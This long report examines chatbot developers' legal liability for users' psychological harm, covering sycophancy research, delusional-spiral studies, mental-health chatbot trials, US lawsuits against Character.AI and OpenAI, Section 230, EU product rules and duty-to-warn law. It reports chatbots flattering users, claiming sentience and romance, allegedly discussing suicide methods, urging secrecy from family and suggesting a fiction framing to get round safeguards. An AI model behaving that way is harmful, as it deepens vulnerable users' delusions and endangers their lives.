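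Sycophancy would be hard to call unforeseeable. Anthropic says it began testing Claude for it in 2022, before the first public release, and researchers had shown by 2023 that human feedback can encourage it. OpenAI acted quickly once users complained, but the complaints came from people who found the flattery ridiculous. Someone in a mental health crisis might not have found it ridiculous and might have rated the response positively.

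In a study of Claude conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that users approved more often than average of conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, judgments or actions. Users who rate their conversations are unusual, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may want to defer to someone else. Still, a developer that relies on approval ratings to find its chatbot's worst conversations will probably miss many of them.

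Retraining can make a chatbot less sycophantic. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Often Claude had agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. When users pushed back against Claude's answer, the rate rose from 9% to 18%. Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship problems that imitated this pressure, and one of them, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions. The company does not attribute the whole improvement to the new training, because many other things had changed between the two models.

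The test-case user spent weeks talking about a divorce, the kind of subject on which Claude was most often sycophantic in absolute terms. A chatbot that agreed every evening that the former spouse was cruel and the user blameless might feel like the best listener the user had ever had, but it could also make it harder for them to turn to mutual friends.

Developers choose how much their chatbots push back on users. When Anthropic had newer models take over old conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, its small Haiku 4.5 model corrected course 37% of the time and the larger Opus 4.5 10%. The company had trained Haiku to push back more, found that this could feel excessive to users, and reduced it in Opus. It describes the result as a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. Opus did very well on other tests of sycophancy, so the choice may have been reasonable. Anthropic made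 it with test results at hand, and a court can examine a decision like that more easily than the inner workings of a model.

The fullest record of how badly such conversations can go is in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), for which Moore and colleagues studied more than 390,000 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in about a fifth of their messages. About 15% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and 69 messages expressed suicidal thoughts. Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. A Stanford policy brief by Moore and three colleagues adds that most people who went through these spirals believed their chatbot was sentient and had formed a strong bond with it.

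Many of the 19 people came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and others had already appeared in the press, so their cases cannot show how common such spirals are. It is also unclear from the logs whether the claims of sentience kept people talking or whether people who talked for a very long time ended up asking about sentience. The logs do provide a detailed description of the danger signs, which a developer can look for in its own traffic.

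### What trials have found

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from a chatbot built for treatment. Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a generative chatbot they had trained on therapy dialogues written by experts, and published the results in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. Among those with depression, symptom scores on a 27-point scale fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. Anxiety and concerns about eating and weight also improved more with Therabot, and the advantage remained at eight weeks.

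A difference of 3.5 points is large enough for a patient to notice. But comparison with a waiting list favours the chatbot, because people on the list get nothing and know it. Some of the benefit may have come from having anything to talk to. The researchers also monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times because a participant seemed to be in danger, and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written. So the trial tested a specialised chatbot supervised by clinical staff, while the user in the test case has a general-purpose chatbot without that supervision.

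Older, scripted chatbots have also helped. *A Conditional Companion* (2026) describes a controlled trial in which one of them, Woebot, significantly reduced symptoms of depression over two weeks. It also notes that most studies of such chatbots tested whether people would accept and use them, and few tracked users' mental health for long. Company ties are common in this field. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish at several institutions. Two of the six authors work for the company that makes the app and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. The paper discloses these ties, and only the other three authors handled recruitment and data collection. That is a sensible precaution, but independent trials would be stronger evidence.

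Only one large randomised experiment has looked at heavy everyday use of a general-purpose chatbot over several weeks, and its results are less clear. Researchers from OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages for *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. They then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

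The assigned conditions made modest differences. Voice looked somewhat better than text for loneliness and dependence, but the advantage faded among heavy users. People who had to discuss personal matters ended up slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable by the end, which was the finding that got the most attention. However, participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led people to talk more. Since everyone had a chatbot, the experiment also could not show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier than they would have been without it.

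A developer could run the missing comparison by randomly giving some users a version that encourages them to stop after half an hour or to ring a friend, then asking both groups a month later how they were doing. This would be cheap for a company that already compares versions of its product on large numbers of users.

### What users say about benefit

Many people say that chatbots help them. *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, by Miers and Yeh of the University of Akron School of Law, cites a study of more than 1,000 Replika users, 30 of whom said it had helped them avoid suicide. It also cites a study of people aged 12 to 21, in which more than 92% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it helpful. Miers and Yeh want less liability for developers, but the studies do not depend on that view.

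If the thirty people in a thousand who credited a chatbot with saving them are right, that is a lot of people. But people often survive a suicidal crisis without help, and someone who was talking to a chatbot at the time may credit it for their survival. A survey also leaves out anyone who died. Lawsuits that blame chatbots for particular deaths have the conversations as evidence, which is more than a survey answer provides, but they can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot either.

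It is easier to see *why* a chatbot might help. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had turned to AI for comfort or help. Most were already getting clinical care. The respondents' most common reason for turning to a chatbot was that they did not want to burden other people. Psychologists regard feeling like a burden as one of the things that lead people to want to die. Because a chatbot can't be burdened, someone who would never ring a friend at two in the morning may be willing to type to one. Miers and Yeh add that fear of the police or of forced treatment keeps some people away from crisis lines.

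In the same survey, participants reported similar benefits whether or not they had been suicidal in the past year, but those who had been suicidal described more reliance on AI and more replies that made harm easier. Participants at greater clinical risk were also less keen on having the chatbot direct them to crisis services. That fits the fear that a cold referral drives some people away. It also means a developer cannot choose safeguards simply by asking its most endangered users which ones they want. Participants ranked honesty above warmth, although approval ratings tend to reward the opposite.

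Developers also have some evidence of benefit. Anthropic found that when people sought advice, comfort or company from Claude, their messages usually became more positive during the conversation. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because a flattering chatbot would also improve people's mood by the end of a conversation, and the logs don't show how they felt the next day.

Judging by trials, surveys and logs together, chatbots probably comfort many people with mild or moderate troubles and seriously harm a much smaller number. The relative size of these two effects is unknown.

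### Whether chatbots raise or lower suicide rates

Nobody knows whether chatbots have caused more suicides than they have prevented. The main obstacle is that suicide is rare. At roughly the American rate of 14 deaths per 100,000 people a year, a trial would need about 2.5 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in suicides within a year. The Therabot trial had 210 people in total. A trial would need far fewer people if it recruited those at high risk or counted suicide attempts as well as deaths. But according to Varadarajan and colleagues, chatbot trials tend to exclude people with acute or high-risk conditions, whose outcomes matter most here.

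National suicide statistics are also of little help in measuring chatbots' effect. The American suicide rate rose 37% between 2000 and 2018, before ChatGPT was released, and has stayed near its record level since. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If chatbots caused or prevented 500 deaths a year, the total would change by about 1%, which is too small to distinguish from normal yearly variation.

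Counting the deaths of people who used chatbots would also be misleading because many users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in 2025 would have died by suicide within a year, and many of them would have mentioned their despair to it. To learn anything from such deaths, researchers would have to compare them with deaths among similar people who did not use a chatbot, or who used one with different safeguards.

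Only developers have enough users to study these effects, but they don't know what happens to those users afterward. Anthropic has suggested following up with people after they get guidance from Claude. A more ambitious study would ask users for permission to link their accounts to health and death records, with outside researchers holding the data. Many users would reasonably refuse, and those who agreed might differ from those who did not. A study of several million volunteers could still narrow the range of possible answers a good deal.

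A chatbot could have opposite effects on different people that an average would not show. It might help a hundred lonely users and worsen the delusions of one user with psychosis. A court hearing a case about that one user will ask whether the company took reasonable care with people like them, and proof that the other hundred were better off would not settle that question.

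## The ordinary duty of reasonable care in the courts

An injured user can sue a chatbot's developer without proving that the developer owes professional duties. Everyone owes ordinary reasonable care, and companies that sell defective products are liable for the injuries they cause. If the user has died, close relatives can usually claim for their own loss (*wrongful death*), and the estate can pursue the claim the user could have brought (a *survival action*). Most American suits against chatbot companies combine several of the claims below.

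| Claim | What the claimant must prove | What the claimant can win |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care and so caused a foreseeable injury | Damages |
| Design defect | The company sold a product with an unreasonably dangerous design, and the design caused the injury | Damages |
| Failure to warn | The company gave no adequate warning of a danger it knew or should have known about, and a warning would have prevented the injury | Damages |
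| Deceptive trade practice | The company misled customers in a way likely to affect a reasonable person and, in a private suit, this usually cost the claimant money | Mainly refunds and court orders, plus civil penalties if a state sues |

### What makes each claim difficult

Negligence depends on which precautions were reasonable. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula: a party is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the injury, P, times the size of the loss, L, or B < P × L. Suppose that a system for noticing danger that builds up over many conversations would cost a developer $20 million a year, including the nuisance of false alarms, and would prevent three deaths a year. If a court valued each life at $13 million, roughly the figure American transport regulators use, the expected loss would be $39 million, and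 leaving the system out would be careless. Juries rarely see the formula, but lawyers make similar arguments. P is hard to estimate for chatbots because nobody knows how many deaths a given safeguard prevents.

Courts normally judge design defects under *strict liability*, which makes a seller pay for injuries from a defective product even if the seller was careful. In California, a claimant can show either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that its design caused the injury, in which case the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Many other states require the claimant to describe a safer design that the company could have used. A developer's next model might serve as that design. For example, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 did better than the August version in OpenAI's own tests on suicide and self-harm. Evidence rules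 often stop claimants from using later improvements to prove fault, but generally let them use those improvements to show that a safer design was feasible if the company denies it.

Strict liability applies only to products, and American courts have traditionally refused to treat the words in a book as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had picked mushrooms with the help of an encyclopedia, eaten them and needed liver transplants. The court accepted that the book's paper and ink were a product, but not the ideas in it. A chatbot is software that a company designs and tests, but most of what the user receives is words.

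In a failure-to-warn claim, a notice that chatbots make mistakes is probably too vague, because it doesn't mention that weeks of agreeable conversation can deepen a delusion. The claimant must also show that a better warning would have changed what happened. A parent who would have taken the app away can show this more easily than the family of a lonely adult who might have clicked past the warning.

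Deceptive-practice law does little to compensate injured people. Florida's statute excludes claims for personal injury or death. California's unfair competition law gives a private claimant only restitution and court orders, and only if the claimant lost money or property. A state attorney general can, however, enforce deceptive-practice law without waiting for an injured person to sue.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

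The most detailed American ruling on these questions is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, which Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued on 21 May 2025. The defendants had asked her to dismiss the case. When ruling on such a request, a judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim.

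Megan Garcia alleged that her son, Sewell Setzer III, began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mostly with characters based on *Game of Thrones*, but also with one presented as a licensed therapist. He became withdrawn and left his school basketball team. His parents took him to a human therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 he hinted to a character he had come to love that he might "come home" to her. The character encouraged him, and moments later he took his own life. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders and licensed the company's technology.

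Character Technologies argued that strict liability did not apply because its chatbot was software and not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes Conway's ruling that Character.AI is a product as far as the claims concern defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included having no age checks and no way for users to report problems.

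In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls this distinction nonsensical because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. That goes too far for some features, since a company can add an age check or a session time limit without deciding what its chatbot should say. The objection is stronger for sycophancy, which consists of the chatbot's choice of words. The adult in the test case would gain nothing from an age check, so a design claim for that user would have to rest on features much harder to separate from what the chatbot says, such as how it recognises a crisis and how readily it agrees.

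The defendants' other main argument was that the First Amendment barred the whole suit, because users have a right to receive what the chatbot writes. Conway let the defendants assert their users' rights but was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared Character.AI to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, but in Conway's view they had not explained *how* it was similar, or "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". Goldman answers that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the real question is whose speech they are. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls the court's analysis cursory and notes that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades.

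Goldman is probably right that Conway's doubt about whether chatbot output is speech will not last, but a claimant could still win if it is speech. In 1988 a California appeals court threw out a suit that blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for a young man's suicide. Courts have more reason to expect care from a chatbot's developer, because a recorded song is the same for every listener, while a chatbot writes its reply for one person, who may just have written that they want to die.

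On negligence, Conway held that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control it. The failure-to-warn claim survived because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known about the danger. The deceptive-practice claim survived because characters insisted that they were real people, and some carried labels such as "Psychologist". A company that makes no such statements, like the one in the test case, would be harder to sue on that ground. Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

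The court kept Google in the case. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the model and supplied the specialised computing that the app needed. If true, that could make Google liable as the maker of a defective component, and for knowingly helping a company distribute a dangerous product. Goldman worries that this reasoning could expose any company that lets others build on its model to liability. But it also gives injured people someone else to sue if a small developer runs out of money.

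### The settlement and the bankruptcy

No jury heard Garcia's evidence. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also settled suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, but the court papers did not disclose the terms, according to the Associated Press (2026). In late February the Garcia settlement was still pending while a law firm claimed a share of it, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Because the parties settled, no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other judges may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it.

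Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself under a court's supervision. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) quotes its chief executive on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The company would have been in trouble even without any lawsuits. It spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million, according to figures from the news site 404 Media cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

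Character.AI has between $50 million and $100 million in assets, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts its debts at more than $50 million. A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company, and people with injury claims are usually paid after lenders whose loans are secured on its assets. Garcia and the other families who settled in January may already have their money, perhaps from Google. A family that had not settled would have to compete with the other creditors for whatever is left, however strong its evidence. States make drivers carry insurance because people who cause injuries may be unable to pay for them, but no general American rule requires chatbot developers to carry it.

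The bankruptcy did give public officials a chance to act. Bot Mutiny also reports that a coalition of state attorneys general told the court any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy, and reserved the right to object.

### The cases against OpenAI

OpenAI is far larger and now faces most of the litigation. The best-known private suit concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents' amended complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.*, written by the law firm Edelson PC, makes seven claims. Four are for defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The other three are for unfair competition, wrongful death and a survival action.

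The Raines allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon confiding in it. They say it discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from letting his family see signs of his plans. By their account, he went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April. No court has decided whether these allegations are true or whether they make OpenAI liable.

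The complaint also relies on changes to OpenAI's written rules. The Raines say that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024, days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI told the model to give users who raised the subject space "to feel heard and understood" and never to leave the conversation. The Raines call this a decision to put engagement ahead of safety. But many clinicians would object to a chatbot that refuses to discuss self-harm with a suicidal person, and OpenAI can defend the change on that ground. Internal messages and test results could show why OpenAI made the change. A court can order OpenAI to hand those over, which is one of the main advantages lawsuits have over published codes of ethics.

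In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court granted a request to manage twelve California cases together in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) (Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431). OpenAI supported coordination, and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases until a coordination judge took over, so OpenAI and the families could not yet argue over whether the complaints were legally sound. Tech Justice Law Project's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP* confirms that the cases will be centralised in San Francisco. The group, which represents several of the plaintiffs, filed four more suits with other lawyers in October 2026 and expects them to join the coordinated proceeding.

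A separate federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, and ChatGPT allegedly played a part. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss or pause the case because of related state litigation. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 because the state cases would not resolve all the claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Federal courts dismiss or pause cases because of parallel state litigation only in exceptional circumstances, so the ruling is little evidence of whether OpenAI is liable.

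Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states share lawyers and long identical passages but filed separately, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not. Their examples include the age ratings OpenAI chose for its app and a pledge of computing power for safety research that they say it did not keep. They also accuse it of using sycophancy and imitated emotion to build dependence, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

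OpenAI replied that it already has protections for children and will keep improving them, and that it wants policies for the whole industry (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). It also said that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. With that average, a small number of teenagers could still be spending many hours on it, and the states are most worried about those users.

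The states can win penalties by proving that OpenAI misled consumers, without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. In August 2026, Meta settled claims by nearly every state by agreeing to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. A settlement like that can change a product for people who have not yet been hurt. However, a case over misleading claims can also end with the company making fewer claims about its product without changing it.

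As of early December 2026, no jury appears to have decided whether OpenAI is liable for a user's suicide.

### How OpenAI defends itself

OpenAI set out its main defences in its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit. It argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT. OpenAI's terms of use required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. The Raines say that ChatGPT suggested a way around the safeguards when it told Adam it could discuss suicide if this was for a story.

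Misuse usually defeats a product claim only if the company could not have foreseen it. OpenAI would struggle to show that it could not have foreseen suicidal conversations, since it publishes estimates of how many people have them. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce damages. In California, if a jury set damages at $5 million and found the user 40% at fault, the company would pay $3 million.

OpenAI's terms also include a clause stating that people use the service at their own risk. Such a clause binds adults more easily than children, who can often cancel their contracts. A contract generally cannot excuse a seller from strict liability for a consumer's physical injury. Courts sometimes enforce a waiver of ordinary negligence, but California courts refuse to enforce one for gross negligence and are suspicious of waivers for essential services.

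OpenAI has used terms that send American consumers' disputes to private arbitration, and such terms could matter more to the adult in the test case. An arbitrator can award damages, but there is no jury, the hearing is usually private, and the decision sets no precedent. A series of such cases could compensate several families without other users learning of the danger. Relatives suing for their own loss can sometimes avoid arbitration because they never accepted the terms, although states differ on this. The arbitration terms do not bind a state attorney general.

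On causation, OpenAI said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Those facts, if correct, would help the company, but prior illness is not a complete defence. A careless party is liable for the harm it causes even if the victim was unusually vulnerable, so a driver who hits someone with brittle bones pays for the broken bones. The victim must still show that the company caused some harm. In a suit described in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder says that ChatGPT worsened his existing delusions. To win, he doesn't have to show that it caused the disorder, but he must separate the harm it caused from the harm the illness would have caused anyway.

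OpenAI also disputes foreseeability when a user hurts someone else. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman in a 2025 university shooting was planning and that it had no duty to warn anyone.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user libels someone on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook. The protection does not cover content that the service created or developed, even in part.

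A chatbot's reply seems to be content of that kind, because no other person wrote it and the developer trained the model that did. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that, for this reason, the law might not cover text generated by AI. Two of the law's original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have also said that it does not cover generative AI.

Defenders of immunity reply that a model recombines what other people wrote and responds to what the user asked. Courts have protected search engines, which also produce short summaries automatically. This argument is strongest when a chatbot closely repeats a source, such as a newspaper article containing a false statement. It is weak for a reply to a suicidal user, because no third party composed the reply and its content depends on how the developer trained the model to handle such messages.

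Companies have a somewhat better case when users help write the characters, as on Character.AI, where a user can supply a character's name and description. But Garcia alleged that even these characters depended mainly on the company's own programming and training data, and the defendants based their motion mostly on other arguments.

Claimants can also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over design. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed how fast a user was travelling, after their sons died in a speeding car. The court reasoned that the parents were suing over Snap's own product, not anyone's post. This resembles Conway's distinction between an app and the ideas in it, and has the same weakness when the alleged defect is how a chatbot talks. OpenAI reportedly raised Section 230 in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, so the California courts may have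 to decide whether it applies.

### The European Union's new rules

European law will soon settle some of these disputes in the claimant's favour. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by then. It expressly treats software as a product, including software that runs on a company's servers. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove that the company was careless.

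The directive covers physical injury and medically recognised harm to psychological health, but not ordinary distress. A user who needed treatment for delusions after months of using a chatbot could therefore bring a claim even if they had not attempted suicide.

It also eases the burden of proof. If the claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions. It cannot use its terms of service to exclude liability to the injured person.

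In most member states, companies can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That would be hard to argue about sycophancy, which researchers had described years earlier. The directive's preamble, which says that information is not a product, may help them more. In 2021, under the older rules, the EU's highest court held that printing bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. A developer will argue that a harmful reply is also just bad advice, while the claimant will argue that the defect lies in the software that produced it, which is close to what Garcia argued in Florida.

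### Negligence in the test case

Suppose the user in the test case dies by suicide the same night and the family sues in an American court. The family could probably show that the company owed a *duty of care*, because the company released a product that talks to people in distress and the company controls how it does so. The company might argue that it merely failed to rescue a stranger, which American law usually permits. That argument fails against a complaint about what the chatbot wrote, but it is stronger against a complaint that no employee phoned for help.

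*Breach* depends on the chatbot's reply and on the company's preparations. If the chatbot listed suicide methods, the family would have strong evidence, but one terrible answer alone does not prove carelessness. The family would ask whether the company had tested conversations that lasted for weeks, what it found, and whether it released the model anyway. If the chatbot responded kindly, gave a crisis number and stayed in the conversation, the family would have little to criticise about that night and would have to argue that the company had been careless earlier, for example by releasing a chatbot it knew would encourage users to give up on friends.

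*Causation* is likely to be the hardest element. The family must show that the user would probably have lived if the company had taken proper care, which normally means a chance of more than 50%. If a missing safeguard would have cut deaths among similar users from 100 a year to 70, and nothing shows which 30 people it would have saved, each of the 100 had only a 30% chance of being saved. Every family would then lose, even though the company's carelessness caused 30 deaths. Many states let patients recover for a lost chance of survival in medical malpractice cases, but courts rarely extend this rule to ordinary negligence. The family's best evidence is the chat log, which may show that this user was hesitating until a particular reply.

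The company would also argue that suicide is the user's own act and breaks the chain of causation. Courts traditionally accepted this argument, and some still do, but many reject it if suicide was the danger that made the conduct careless. The user's last message helps the family because it put the danger in writing. It does not help with the first eight weeks unless earlier messages contained signs that a careful company would have looked for.

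*Injury* is obvious if the user dies or survives a suicide attempt with physical harm. If the user only becomes more isolated and miserable, American courts are much less willing to award damages, since most states restrict negligence claims for emotional harm alone, so the user has little to sue for until something worse happens. A state attorney general could act sooner, but would have to find a misleading statement by the company, which has never called its chatbot therapy, or persuade a court that the design itself was unfair.

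## Duties when a user or another person is in danger

Plaintiffs in several lawsuits against OpenAI argue that the company knew a user was dangerous and should have warned the police or the victim. Such claims are difficult because American law rarely requires anyone to protect a stranger. The main exceptions are for people who created the danger and for people in a *special relationship*, either with the person in danger or with the person who threatens them. Schools have such a relationship with their pupils, and prisons with their inmates. Psychotherapists have one with their patients, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court held that it can oblige them to protect other people.

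### Tarasoff v. Regents

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly, thought he seemed rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later Poddar killed her. Her parents sued the university, the therapists and the police.

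The court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim if they conclude, or a competent therapist would have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to that person. Depending on the facts, reasonable care might mean warning the victim, calling the police or doing something else. The defendants objected that therapists cannot reliably predict violence and that patients will not speak freely without confidentiality. The court replied that it required only a reasonable therapist's judgment, and that confidentiality must give way when other people are in danger. It also found that the campus police, although they had detained Poddar, owed Tarasoff no such duty because they had no special relationship with either of them.

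Courts and legislatures soon narrowed the duty. In 1980 the California court rejected a claim against a county that had released a violent teenager who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in the neighbourhood and then did so. The court reasoned that warning every parent in the area would have done little good. A 1985 statute limited therapists' liability to cases in which the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Therapists meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, by the law professor Anat Lior (2026), counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit but do not require it, and four that recognise no such duty. States also disagree about who can sue. In 2016 Washington's highest court extended the duty to all foreseeable victims, including people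 the patient never named.

A different rule applies when a patient is suicidal. Accepting the patient for treatment gives the therapist a duty to treat them competently, which can include assessing the risk, removing the means or arranging a hospital stay. In 1978 a California appeals court held that a psychiatrist had no duty to warn a suicidal patient's parents, but it accepted that a psychiatrist could be liable for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the death.

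People who counsel without a licence usually owe much less. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who had died by suicide sued the pastors who had counselled him. The California Supreme Court held that the pastors had no legal duty to refer him to a professional, even if they could foresee the suicide. It worried that such a duty would discourage people from offering counselling. The company in the test case would cite this decision, since it too offers conversation without claiming to treat anyone. The family could answer that the company, unlike the church, sells a product that it designed.

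### Three disputes about warnings

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning". Employees discussed calling the police. The company closed the account but did not report it, because it saw no immediate risk of severe physical harm to others, its threshold for a police report. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only later. On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then died by suicide.

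The main factual dispute is over who decided not to alert the police. The claimants allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the Canadian police, but that the company's public relations side overruled them. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that OpenAI calls this false. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

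Dozens of victims and relatives have sued in federal court in San Francisco, alleging negligence and aiding and abetting the shooting. The government of British Columbia joined them on 21 September 2026, saying that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). The province wants money for the town's recovery, including a replacement school, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026).

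OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia's courts. In a motion to dismiss, it also argues that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports that a less redacted version of the motion became public on 7 December. OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley has so far ruled on secrecy. On 3 December she rejected OpenAI's request to seal all the quoted conversations and allowed only narrow redactions.

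The Florida case is harder for the claimants because, unlike the Tumbler Ridge suits, it does not rest on a known decision by employees not to report conversations they had read. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. Survivors and relatives allege that he had discussed mass shootings, notoriety and the campus with ChatGPT, and that it helped him plan. In September 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss one of their suits, arguing, as Law360 reported, that it could not have known of the plan and had no duty to warn. It also relies on free speech. The widow of one victim replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

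In the third dispute, the potential victim identified herself to OpenAI. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that GPT-4o reinforced her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write clinical-sounding reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients. OpenAI's systems flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025 and closed it, but an employee restored it after a review the next day. In November she reported him to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and, she says, did nothing more. Police arrested him in January 2026 on charges that included communicating bomb threats. A court found him unfit to stand trial, and he was due for release from a mental health facility when she sued in April. These allegations come from her complaint, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions*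 quotes at length.

Within days, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked until a further hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers his chat logs. OpenAI said it had suspended the account the day before Doe sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). A judge can grant a temporary order like this one to prevent harm while a case is pending. The order did not settle whether OpenAI had a duty to warn Doe or anyone else.

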